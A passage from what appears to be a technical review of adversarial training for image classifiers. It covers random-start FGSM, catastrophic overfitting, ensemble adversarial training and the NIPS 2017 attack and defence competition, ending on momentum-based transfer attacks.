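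It also does not hold for IRv2-adv, where the two-step attack was stronger. Following the gradient in the first step gained 4.1 points over a random first step on this model, compared with 13.6 points on the ordinary Inception ResNet v2, so the gradient was much less useful but still better than a random direction. The approximation ratio does not reflect this difference from Inception v3, since it fell similarly for both architectures, from 17% to 8% for Inception ResNet v2 and from 19% to 7% for Inception v3.

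The random step makes perturbations transfer less well, probably in part because it leaves about half of the pixels unchanged, which weakens the attack on other models. In Tramèr and colleagues' transfer tests, FGSM did the most damage, ahead of both R+Step-LL and iterative attacks. R+FGSM is therefore mainly useful to an attacker who has the target's gradient or can estimate it. They point out that an attacker could estimate the gradient by querying the target for class probabilities, but that the attack does not apply if the target returns only labels.

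### Training on randomised perturbations

If R+FGSM gets past the misleading region, a defender might train on R+FGSM images. Tramèr and colleagues trained a convolutional network this way on MNIST. After 100 epochs, the network correctly classified more than 90% of R+FGSM images, but only 18.0% of images from a 20-step PGD attack.

The one-pixel example suggests how a network can adapt to R+FGSM. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the attack only uses the slope at −0.5 and +0.5. Training only has to reverse the slope in a small region around +0.5 for the gradient step from there to lead back to the clean image, as it already does from −0.5. The attack then reaches a loss of 0.5 whichever random step it takes, although the highest loss within the permitted range is still 3.

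Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter changed both the start and the step in *Fast is better than free*. Their start $\eta$ is uniformly random over the whole permitted box, so a pixel can begin anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Their gradient step is larger than the limit, and they clip the result back into the box:

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\eta + 1.25\,\epsilon\;\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x+\eta, y))\big).$$

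On the one-pixel classifier, the random start lands in the dip 5% of the time, and the attack reaches an average loss of about 2.5. Reversing the slope in a second region of the same width would send the gradient step the wrong way for only another 5% of starts, so a few small dips can't disable the attack.

They compared their version with R+FGSM as training methods on MNIST, at $\epsilon = 0.3$ with ten random seeds. They used a step of $\epsilon$ here instead of $1.25\epsilon$. The last column gives the root-mean-square change per pixel as a share of $\epsilon$, calculated from the start and the step. This calculation assumes that random and gradient signs are independent and ignores the limits on valid pixel values. FGSM's share is 1.

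| Start | Step | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.6 ± 36.1 | 0.71 |
| ±0.15 | 0.30 | 26.5 ± 32.5 | 0.79 |
| Uniform up to 0.30 | 0.15 | 72.9 ± 10.4 | 0.66 |
| Uniform up to 0.30 | 0.30 | 86.2 ± 0.8 | 0.82 |

Most of the difference came from the uniform start. A standard deviation of 36 points means some of the networks trained on R+FGSM were quite robust and others barely robust, so the 18.0% that Tramèr and colleagues reported may be due in large part to chance in a single run.

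On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, Wong, Rice and Kolter tested each network with 50-step PGD and ten random restarts. FGSM training without a random start gave 0.0% accuracy. Adding a uniform random start raised this to 44.0%, and also increasing the step size to $1.25\epsilon$ raised it to 46.1%. Seven-step PGD training on the same fast schedule reached 50.7%. The start didn't have to be random, since starting from the previous batch's perturbations gave 42.4%.

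They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 12 hours on four graphics cards. It had 43.4% top-1 accuracy under the same attack at $\epsilon = 2/255$, and a second network had 30.2% at 4/255. The 2016 model scored 29.1% at $\epsilon = 2$ under Iter-LL, a much weaker attack. One-step training can therefore produce real robustness on ImageNet. However, the two networks had lower clean accuracy (60.9% and 55.5%), and the perturbations were only an eighth and a quarter as large as the largest ones in 2016.

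The ImageNet result is also poor evidence that the random start prevents collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the training with plain FGSM, which has no random start, and saw no collapse at either $\epsilon$. The one-step attack apparently stays accurate enough without it when $\epsilon$ is this small.

### The collapse returns

In *Fast is better than free*, the random start did not always prevent catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a step size of $2\epsilon$ brought accuracy under PGD back to 0.0%. A step that large moves every pixel to the edge of its allowed range, wherever it started, so the final perturbation is the same size as FGSM's. Certain learning-rate schedules and longer training could also cause catastrophic overfitting.

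When Wong, Rice and Kolter ran PGD on a collapsed network, the harmful perturbations tended to lie between zero and the limit, rather than near the limit as on a robust network. This resembles the one-pixel classifier, where the full FGSM step is harmless but a much smaller one does damage. Wong et al. suggested that the network had learned to resist only the perturbation sizes used in training, which are 0 and $\pm\epsilon$ for FGSM or R+FGSM with $\alpha = \epsilon/2$. They also suggested that training examples need to span the whole box.

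They also proposed a safeguard that takes little compute. After each epoch, it runs a five-step PGD attack on one training batch and stops training if accuracy suddenly drops. For FGSM without a random start, this produced a network with 38.9% accuracy under PGD. Because training stopped early, clean accuracy was only 71.1%, against 85.2% for the full run. The safeguard only detects the degenerate minimum, which remains in the training objective.

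### Why a random start helps

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start only extends the range of perturbation sizes at which one-step training works. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to $\epsilon = 6/255$ and random-start training up to 9/255. At 10/255, the random-start networks had 0% accuracy under PGD.

They also tested the idea that training examples must span the box. They trained networks on ten-step PGD but pushed every pixel of the final perturbation to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, leaving no intermediate values. These networks reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. The size of the perturbation therefore doesn't need to vary if the attack finds its corner of the box in several steps. Variety could still matter for one-step attacks, which they did not test.

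Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. For a uniform start, a step of size $\alpha$ up to $2\epsilon$, and $d$ pixel values,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$, this gives a typical change of $0.89\epsilon$ per pixel, or about 7/255 when $\epsilon = 8/255$. With $\alpha = 2\epsilon$, it gives exactly $\epsilon$, the same as FGSM, and the collapse came back at that step size. A linear estimate of the loss tends to be more accurate for a shorter perturbation, because the error grows roughly with the square of the length.

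If this explanation is right, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as the random start, and it did. With early stopping, the two kinds of network reached accuracies of 45.4% and 45.6% when tested at 8/255, compared with 36.4% for FGSM with the full step.

Length can't be the whole story, though. In the MNIST comparison, R+FGSM had shorter perturbations than the uniform start with a full step, yet its networks were far less robust. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, give a stronger counterexample. Their method, N-FGSM, draws noise of up to $2\epsilon$ per pixel, adds a full FGSM step and does not clip the result back into the box:

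$$x^{adv} = x + \eta + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x+\eta, y)\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{U}[-2\epsilon, 2\epsilon]^d.$$

If the noise and gradient are independent, each pixel typically changes by $\sqrt{4/3 + 1}\,\epsilon$, or about $1.5\epsilon$. These perturbations are much larger than FGSM's, but the networks still avoided the collapse at radii where random-start FGSM failed. In these experiments, random-start FGSM failed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion's random-start networks had survived at that radius, so the limit evidently depends on details of the training.

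de Jorge and colleagues argue that clipping creates a conflict between noise and attack. If a pixel starts at $0.9\epsilon$ and the gradient step would raise it, clipping leaves only $0.1\epsilon$ of that step. The stronger the noise, the more of the attack the clipping removes, and the more the training images resemble images with random noise. N-FGSM treats the noisy image as the starting image and keeps the whole gradient step. Plots of the loss after training show none of the distortion seen with FGSM or random-start FGSM, so strong noise seems to smooth the loss around the images. That fits with the fact that the gradient's accuracy matters more than the perturbation's length, but it describes the effect without showing how the noise produces it.

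*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes instead that the random start helps a network recover from a collapse rather than prevent it. When the gradient at the clean image has become useless, the gradient at a random starting point may still be useful, and training on the resulting image can repair the network. To test this, the study removed the random start and ran a few batches of PGD training whenever a collapse occurred. The network collapsed and recovered several times and kept its robustness, while ordinary random-start training collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. This shows that recovering from collapses is enough to keep a network robust, but not that the random start normally works by helping it recover.

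### What later tests found

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) retrained more than twenty methods under the same conditions, with three runs each at $\epsilon = 8/255$. The table gives percent accuracy under AutoAttack. Tiny-ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes.

| Training attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3 | 14.9 ± 3.8 |
| FGSM with a uniform start | 43.1 ± 5.3 | 16.3 ± 0.7 |
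| N-FGSM | 47.8 ± 0.4 | 18.8 ± 0.1 |
| PGD with averaged parameters | 50.5 ± 0.2 | 19.8 ± 0.2 |

For each run, Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD on held-out images. This hides collapses, because the saved network can come from an epoch before the collapse, and it explains why plain FGSM scores 37.3% rather than zero. The uniform start's spread of 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 suggests that its runs still differed widely. N-FGSM was more accurate and more consistent across runs, and it took little more than a quarter of PGD's training time.

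The size of the noise seems to matter as well as the missing clipping. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a control experiment under the benchmark's protocol, with a uniform start of up to $\epsilon$ and no projection back into the box, in which one of three runs collapsed. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that even N-FGSM, with noise of $2\epsilon$, suffers catastrophic overfitting at larger radii.

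*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, before a collapse, a few of the training perturbations already lower the loss they should raise, as FGSM does on the one-pixel classifier. It proposes a penalty to keep such perturbations from becoming more common. In the benchmark, a version of this method called N-AAER scored 47.4% on CIFAR-10, about the same as N-FGSM.

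Pan (2026) explains in the most detail why such fixes keep failing. He followed a network through its collapse and compared its parameters with a running average of their earlier values, which was still robust. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed network, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy under ten-step PGD. This roughly matches the two-minima argument that a robust model and a degenerate one can have the same training loss.

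The collapse was also more gradual than it looks from one epoch to the next. Over the 200 to 300 batches before it, the cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Afterwards, accuracy rose to 86% under a weak three-step PGD attack, but ten steps defeated the network.

Pan's training method starts with a random step of $\pm\epsilon/2$, as R+FGSM does, followed by a full gradient step and clipping. It also penalizes differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. Two of its four CIFAR-10 runs still collapsed. He then added a rule that resets the parameters to their running average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than eight points. None of the four runs with this rule collapsed, though he notes that this result is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset works only if the average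 is robust, and it failed with plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the parameters.

On this evidence, a random start prevents the collapse when $\epsilon$ is small enough for the data and the training schedule, and strong unclipped noise extends that range. No known choice of noise rules out collapse, and a network can look safe for many epochs before it fails. Nearly all of the evidence comes from small images. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested $\epsilon$ only up to $6/255$, well below the $16/255$ of the 2016 experiment. There the random-start network collapsed after three epochs and the one trained on plain FGSM did not, whereas they had seen the reverse on CIFAR-10. They lacked the resources to repeat the runs with other random seeds, so the difference may be due to chance.

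## Ensemble adversarial training

A random start changes where the attack computes its gradient, but the gradient still comes from the network being trained, and training can still make it a poor guide for the attack. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training perturbations from other networks that are already trained and stay fixed.

Suppose there are $k$ fixed networks with parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$. On the altered images, the method minimises the average of

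$$\frac{1}{k+1}\Big[J(\theta,\, x^{adv}_{\theta},\, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} J(\theta,\, x^{adv}_{\theta_i},\, y)\Big].$$

Only the first perturbation depends on $\theta$. The fixed networks determine the others, so the network in training cannot weaken those perturbations. It can lower its loss on the resulting images only by classifying them better.

The one-pixel classifiers from the discussion of the degenerate minimum show the difference. If the undefended classifier is the only fixed source, the perturbation borrowed from it is always +1. The table applies when half of the training images are clean, a quarter have the FGSM perturbation of the classifier being trained, and a quarter have the borrowed one.

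| Classifier | Clean loss | Loss after own FGSM | Loss after borrowed FGSM | Worst permitted loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.75 |
| With the dip | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.03 |
| With the dip and a low loss next to +1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.30 |
| Robust | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The dip lowered the training loss to that of the robust classifier under ordinary one-step training, but it doesn't under ensemble adversarial training, because the perturbation from another model still lands at +1, where the loss is 3.

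But the third classifier shows that a low training loss still doesn't guarantee robustness. It handles both training perturbations, so its training loss is as low as the robust classifier's, but its loss is 2.7 at +0.9 and falls to 0.1 at +1. The trained network can't weaken the fixed networks' perturbations, but it could still learn to handle only those perturbations. Using several fixed networks makes this harder, and testing with perturbations from networks not used in training can show whether it happened.

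Tramèr and colleagues found that, on v3-adv, perturbations borrowed from undefended networks did more harm than those from the model's own gradient, but far less than R+Step-LL. This suggests that a borrowed perturbation is a better substitute for the inner maximum than one from a masked gradient, but still a weak one. They nevertheless argue that borrowed perturbations are good approximations to the worst permitted ones, since adversarial examples transfer between models.

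Tramèr and colleagues mention two other ways to avoid the degenerate minimum. One is to train on a stronger attack, which takes a lot of computation. The other, proposed by Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer, is to train a second network to generate the perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues expected this to need careful tuning, because one network might overpower the other and lead to a similar degenerate solution.

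### Training the three networks

Each training step on ImageNet worked as follows:

1. Pick a source at random, either the network in training or one of the fixed networks.
2. Compute Step-LL perturbations on that source for half of the images in the batch, and put the altered images in place of the originals.
3. Update the network in training on the mixed batch. The fixed networks stay as they are.

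Picking the source at random for each batch meant that a photograph could come with a different perturbation on each pass through the data. Tramèr and colleagues trained three networks this way:

| Trained network | Architecture | Fixed sources | Share of altered images from its own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| v3-ens3 | Inception v3 | Inception v3, 50-layer ResNet v2 | 1/3 |
| v3-ens4 | Inception v3 | Inception v3, 50-layer ResNet v2, Inception ResNet v2 | 1/4 |
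| IRv2-ens | Inception ResNet v2 | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 | 1/3 |

The 3 and 4 in the names v3-ens3 and v3-ens4 are the total number of sources, including the network being trained. Each network's fixed sources included an undefended network with the same architecture.

The held-out test models were Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. The two Inception v3 models had trained on perturbations from a shallower ResNet v2, so these were not new kinds of network for them. The test is harder for IRv2-ens, which had no plain ResNet among its sources of perturbations.

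In principle, the method takes less computation than ordinary one-step adversarial training. The gradients of a fixed network never change, so one can compute them once for the whole training set and store them. With $k$ fixed sources, only one batch in $k+1$ then needs extra gradients. For a batch of 16 and two fixed sources, the average is 18.7 gradient computations per batch, compared with 24 for ordinary one-step training.

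In practice, Tramèr and colleagues kept all the networks in memory instead of storing the gradients, and made room by halving the batch on each of their 50 machines from 32 images to 16. The two Inception v3 networks needed 450,000 updates, or about 280 passes over the training set, compared with 150,000 updates and 187 passes for the 2016 model. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the slower convergence to the smaller batches and to the altered images being harder. IRv2-ens trained for 175 passes, compared with about 160 for a baseline model of the same architecture.

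### A bound on the error under future attacks

Tramèr and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect protection against new transfer attacks. They treat the problem as one of domain adaptation, in which a model trains on data from several sources and then has to work on data from a different one. Here each source is an attack. Let $\mathcal{A}_i$ be the distribution of images altered with the $i$-th fixed network, and let $\mathcal{A}^*$ be the distribution of images from a future attacker. For a family of networks $\mathcal{H}$ and $N$ training images, with probability at least $1-\tau$,

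$$\big|\hat R(h) - R^*(h)\big| \;\le\; D + 2C_N + O\big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\tau)/N}\big) \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

The left side compares a network's average loss on the altered training images, $\hat R$, with its expected loss under the future attack, $R^*$. On the right, $C_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well networks in the family can fit random labels on $N$ images. Both $C_N$ and the last term go to zero as $N$ grows.

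More training data doesn't shrink the first term, the discrepancy $D$:

$$D = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\; \sup_{h_1,h_2 \in \mathcal{H}} \Big|\Pr_{\mathcal{A}_i}\big[h_1 = h_2\big] - \Pr_{\mathcal{A}^*}\big[h_1 = h_2\big]\Big| .$$

Here $h_1 = h_2$ means that two networks give the same answer on an image. Suppose there is only one fixed source, and two networks agree on 90% of the images altered with it but on only 40% of the future attacker's images. The discrepancy is then at least 0.5, so a network that misclassified 10% of the altered training images could misclassify 60% or more of the new ones without violating the bound. If the discrepancy is at most 0.05, the network's error rate under the new attack is at most 15%, plus the two terms that shrink with $N$.

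According to Tramèr and colleagues, the discrepancy is small when networks rank similarly in robustness under the training attacks and the future attack. Their result means that a network robust to the training attacks also has limited error under a future attack that is not "much stronger" on average.

The bound may guarantee little for real networks. The discrepancy is measured on the worst pair of networks in the whole family, including networks that no training run would produce. If two networks in the family agree on every image from the training attacks and disagree on every image from the new attack, the discrepancy is 1 and the bound allows any error rate. A large family probably contains such a pair, since networks can learn to recognise the traces of a particular attack, as label leaking shows. The argument for the degenerate minimum also assumed a family that can represent very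 complicated functions, and the bound weakens as the family becomes more expressive.

The theorem also covers a simpler procedure than the one Tramèr and colleagues used. That procedure leaves out clean images and perturbations computed from the network being trained. They write that the theorem extends easily to both. This is plausible for clean images, but a network's own perturbations change as it learns, so they don't come from a fixed distribution.

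For the same reason, the bound does not cover white-box attackers, who compute their perturbations on the finished network, or query attackers, who also adapt to it. Against transfer attackers, the protection depends on how closely their methods resemble the training attacks, which a defender cannot know beforehand. Tramèr and colleagues considered stronger guarantees out of reach for ImageNet at the time and turned to experiments.

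### Results under transferred attacks

They attacked each network with 20 transferred attacks at $\epsilon = 16$. The attacks combine five methods (Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD) with four sources (each of the three held-out networks separately, and all three together). The table gives top-1 error rates in percent. The last column gives the error rate under the most harmful of the 20 attacks on each network, and both attack columns use 10,000 test images.

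| Network | Clean | Step-LL, own gradient | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| v3-adv | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| v3-ens3 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| v3-ens4 | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| IRv2-adv | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| IRv2-ens | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

For Inception v3, the worst transferred attack caused an error rate of 40.8% after ordinary one-step adversarial training (v3-adv), compared with 34.0% (v3-ens3) and 33.4% (v3-ens4) after ensemble adversarial training. The improvement is clearer after subtracting each network's error rate on clean images. The attack added 18.8 points for v3-adv, 10.4 for v3-ens3 and 9.2 for v3-ens4. For Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training reduced the added error from 14.7 points to 6.8. Top-5 errors follow the same pattern, with IRv2-ens at 7.9% under the worst transferred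 attack and 5.1% on clean images.

Ensemble adversarial training slightly reduced clean accuracy, by 0.4 points for Inception ResNet v2 and 1.6 to 2.2 points for Inception v3. Adding a third fixed source had little benefit. The worst-case errors of v3-ens3 and v3-ens4 differ by 0.6 points, which could be due to the choice of test images, and v3-ens4 is 0.6 points less accurate on clean images. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from separating the perturbations from the network being trained, and that the variety of sources matters less.

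FGSM was the strongest of the five methods, and combining the three held-out networks gave no stronger attack than using them one at a time. Results were similar for smaller values of $\epsilon$, and for attacks on v3-ens3 and v3-ens4 from an ordinary Inception ResNet v2, which was a training source for v3-ens4 but not for v3-ens3.

An attacker who knows the training procedure might also train a similar network and use it to craft perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues tested one such case and found that perturbations from v3-ens4 did not threaten v3-ens3. All these results concern the transfer methods of 2017, and iterative attacks transferred poorly because of those methods.

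### Results on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.3$ and 12 transferred attacks. They used either one fixed network of the same architecture or three fixed networks of different architectures. The table gives the error rate in percent under the worst transferred attack. The second column repeats the approximation ratio (the share of a strong attack's loss that FGSM reaches) after ordinary one-step training.

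| Architecture | Ratio after ordinary one-step training | Error, ordinary one-step training | Error, one fixed network | Error, three fixed networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 0% | 10.8 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| B, with input dropout | 8% | 8.9 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| C, with tanh activations | 0% | 29.3 | 17.2 | 14.5 |
| D, fully connected | 16% | 32.5 | 38.6 | 29.8 |

A and C, whose gradients no longer produced useful one-step attacks, gained the most. With three fixed networks, their worst-case errors fell by 40% and 51%. B and D had kept more accurate gradients, and their worst-case errors barely improved, although D's average error over the 12 attacks fell from 23.5% to 15.6%. This is what one would expect if the method works mainly by counteracting gradient masking, but four architectures is a small sample. With a single fixed network, D became more vulnerable to the worst attack, so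 training on another network's perturbations doesn't always help.

### Why the white-box error rose

Ensemble training made the ImageNet networks more vulnerable to Step-LL computed on their own gradients. The error rate of v3-ens4 was 43.3%, against 26.6% for v3-adv. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to v3-ens4 training on fewer such examples, since only a quarter of its altered images were perturbed using its own gradients.

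This can't be the only reason. Cutting the share from all to a third raised the error rate of Inception v3 by only 3.4 points, while cutting it from a third to a quarter raised it by another 13.3. Judging by the approximation ratios, the attack itself also seems to have become effective again.

| Network | Share of altered images from its own gradient | Approximation ratio of Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
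| Inception v3 | no adversarial training | 19% |
| v3-adv | all | 7% |
| v3-ens3 | 1/3 | 13% |
| v3-ens4 | 1/4 | 18% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | no adversarial training | 17% |
| IRv2-adv | all | 8% |
| IRv2-ens | 1/3 | 14% |

The less a network trained on its own perturbations, the closer its ratio came to that of an undefended network. This fits the degenerate-minimum explanation, since degrading a network's gradient lowers its training loss only on perturbations computed from that gradient. The higher error of v3-ens4 is therefore partly a good sign, because the one-step attack was again a more accurate test of robustness. The white-box attack on v3-ens4 also caused more error than any transferred attack (43.3% against 33.4%), as it should. For v3-ens3 the order was still reversed (30.0% against 34.0%), so some masking probably remained.

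The undefended Inception v3 has the highest ratio in the table, so a high ratio doesn't make a network robust. But v3-ens4 had almost the same ratio and misclassified 43.3% of Step-LL images, compared with 69.6% for Inception v3. Some of v3-ens4's resistance to that attack was therefore probably real.

Two further measurements support the same conclusion. On v3-adv, R+Step-LL, which takes a random first half-step, had been stronger than the two-step iterative attack, which takes its first half-step along the gradient. After ensemble training, the iterative attack was again the stronger of the two. Tramèr and colleagues also repeated their count of perpendicular adversarial directions. On an ordinary Inception v3, 30% of the images had more than 50 such directions, while on v3-ens3 only a small fraction had many. They take this as a sign of greater robustness, although a misleading gradient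 can also produce a low count.

In their competition report, Kurakin and colleagues say that training on an ensemble's perturbations can largely overcome gradient masking. The ratios support this claim for v3-ens4, but less clearly for the other two networks.

### Attacks that the method does not stop

Although ensemble training recovered the gradient, Tramèr and colleagues state that the networks are not robust to white-box Iter-LL or R+Step-LL attacks, with error rates similar to those of v3-adv. They do not report those rates, but v3-adv misclassified 64.8% of R+Step-LL images, and the 2016 model misclassified 98.5% of Iter-LL images.

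In an experiment described in the competition report, competitor Yerkebulan Berdibekov attacked v3-adv and the three ensemble-trained networks together at $\epsilon = 16$, using a modified version of an iterative attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Of the resulting images, v3-ens3 misclassified 100% and IRv2-ens 94.4%. The sample was apparently only 160 images, but such high rates leave little doubt that both networks are vulnerable to this attack.

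Tramèr and colleagues reply that white-box attacks matter to a black-box defender only if they transfer reliably. Kurakin and colleagues had used the same reasoning for the 2016 model. The argument had stronger support this time because the tests included iterative attacks and several held-out sources, but it still depended on nobody finding an iterative attack that transfers well.

"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" does not test query attacks and lists them as future work, although R+FGSM with a gradient estimated from queries would be an obvious threat to these networks. It also does not test attacks by networks trained to generate perturbations, but it cites a study by Chaowei Xiao and others in which ensemble adversarial training resisted these attacks well on MNIST and CIFAR-10, often better than training on iterative attacks did.

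### The NIPS 2017 competition

Independent teams soon tested the method in a competition on adversarial attacks and defences, which Google Brain organised for the 2017 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS). The final deadline was 1 October. Teams submitted programs in three tracks: non-targeted attacks, which had to cause any wrong answer; targeted attacks, which had to cause a particular wrong answer; and defences, which had to classify the altered images correctly.

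The attacks were black-box and could not query the defences. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers picked an $\epsilon$ of 4, 8, 12 or 16 at random and gave it to the attack, which then had 500 seconds to produce its images. They clipped every result back into the permitted box and ran every defence on it. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks and images:

$$\mathrm{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_j)) = y_j\big],$$

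where $A$ is the set of attacks, $I_j$ is one of $N$ images with the label $y_j$, and the bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Attacks that crashed or ran out of time on any image did not count. After the competition, the organisers also computed a worst-case score, which replaces the average over attacks with the minimum.

The images were new photographs that fitted ImageNet's classes. The organisers labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. The images were probably easier than ordinary test images, because a classifier had already predicted every label. IRv2-ens classified 97.9% of the clean images correctly, compared with about 80% on ImageNet itself.

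IRv2-ens won the first development round, in August, against 69 other submissions. It scored 95.3%, 2.6 points below its clean accuracy, and the second-placed defence scored 89.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network publicly, so attackers could compute perturbations directly on it, and many did. The winning attack used all three ensemble-trained networks among its sources, and most of the final defences built on the released model.

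The final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks, 65 of them targeted. The published scores imply that 145 of the attacks counted. The table gives the accuracy of some of the defences, in percent, on 5,000 secret images.

| Rank | Team | Method | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | Denoising network before the classifier | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | iyswim | Random resizing and padding before IRv2-ens | 92.4 | 25.2 |
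| 4 | erko | Median filter before adversarially trained networks | 91.2 | 29.2 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | Random changes to the image before IRv2-ens | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| 56 | Organisers' baseline | IRv2-ens alone | 77.3 | 1.9 |

IRv2-ens therefore fell from first place, with an average accuracy of 95.3%, to 56th, with 77.3%, and at least one attack reduced its accuracy to 1.9%. The images differed between the rounds and attacks had generally improved, so the release can't account for the whole drop in the average. But an accuracy of 1.9% is what one would expect from a white-box attack on a network without white-box robustness.

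The other defences in the table all changed the image before classifying it. The winning team, from Tsinghua University, trained a network to remove adversarial noise, using 20,000 ImageNet photographs altered with FGSM and I-FGSM on many models. The network's training loss measured the difference between a classifier's internal features, or its outputs, on the clean and denoised images, which worked better than comparing pixels.

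The second-placed team used IRv2-ens without further training. Their program resized each image to a random size between 310 and 330 pixels, padded it randomly to 331 by 331, sometimes flipped it, and averaged the model's predictions over 30 such versions. This raised the average score from 77.3% to 92.4%. The attackers did not know about the random changes, and perturbations that closely fit one network's parameters may stop working when the image is shifted or resized.

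Berdibekov, who entered as erko, smoothed each image with a two-by-two median filter. Against his joint attack on the four adversarially trained networks, the filter cut the error rate of IRv2-ens from 94.4% to 30.6% and that of v3-ens3 from 100% to 57.5%. The attack did not take the filter into account, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it. The filter made almost no difference to networks without adversarial training.

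The average score made the leading defences look much safer than they were, because it gave weak and strong attacks equal weight. About two fifths of the submitted attacks were targeted, and the organisers found these much weaker than the others. A real attacker would use the most effective attack, which reduced the winner's accuracy from 95.3% to 11.8% and the fifth-placed defence's accuracy to 6.8%.

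Moraes's defence had the best worst-case score of any, although it ranked only 24th on average. Tramèr and colleagues note that defences using ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case, and that Moraes's withstood even the attacks aimed directly at the released network. But the network alone had a worst case of 1.9%, so his random changes must have provided most of the protection against those attacks. The attackers computed their perturbations on the network without these changes, so even 53.6% is an upper limit on how well his defence would do against an attacker who knew how it worked.

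## Transfer attacks on the ensemble-trained models

Tramèr and colleagues accepted that white-box iterative attacks defeat their networks, so their defence depended on those attacks not transferring from other models. Later in 2017, Dong and colleagues changed how an iterative attack picks its direction, and its perturbations then transferred better than one-step perturbations, even to the ensemble-trained models. Their team won both attack tracks of the NIPS competition.

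### Adding momentum

Plain I-FGSM uses only the current gradient at each step. Dong and colleagues argue that it therefore tends to end up in small regions where its source network happens to be wrong but other networks are not. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) later found that, without momentum, the gradients at different steps had a cosine similarity close to zero.

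The momentum version, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $g$ of the gradients and moves along its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The total starts at zero. The attack takes $T$ steps of size $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, so no pixel can change by more than $\epsilon$. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. Dividing by it stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total carries over. With $\mu = 0$ the attack is I-FGSM, and with $\mu = 1$ all past gradients count equally. Dong et al. tried values from 0 to 2, and transfer from Inception v3 peaked at about 1.

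Suppose that one pixel's normalised gradients over four steps are 3, −2, 2 and −1, in some small unit. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, which leaves it where it began. The running totals are 3, 1, 3 and 2, all positive, so MI-FGSM raises the pixel at every step. With $\epsilon = 16$ split into ten steps of 1.6, these four steps raise it by 6.4.

Steadier steps also make larger perturbations, which may also explain the better transfer, as Dong et al. mention. If the signs of a pixel's successive steps were unrelated, ten steps of 1.6 would typically leave it about 5 from its original value ($1.6\sqrt{10}$), although the limit is 16. The experiments don't separate the two explanations. When Dong et al. raised the number of steps from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success on other networks fell while MI-FGSM's stayed high, but extra steps also give I-FGSM more chances to undo earlier changes.

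The table gives success rates in percent at $\epsilon = 16$ with a single undefended source model. Dong et al. used 1,000 photographs that all the tested models classify correctly when clean.

| Source | Attack | v3-ens3 | v3-ens4 | IRv2-ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | FGSM | 11.3 | 10.9 | 4.8 |
| Inception v3 | I-FGSM | 7.5 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
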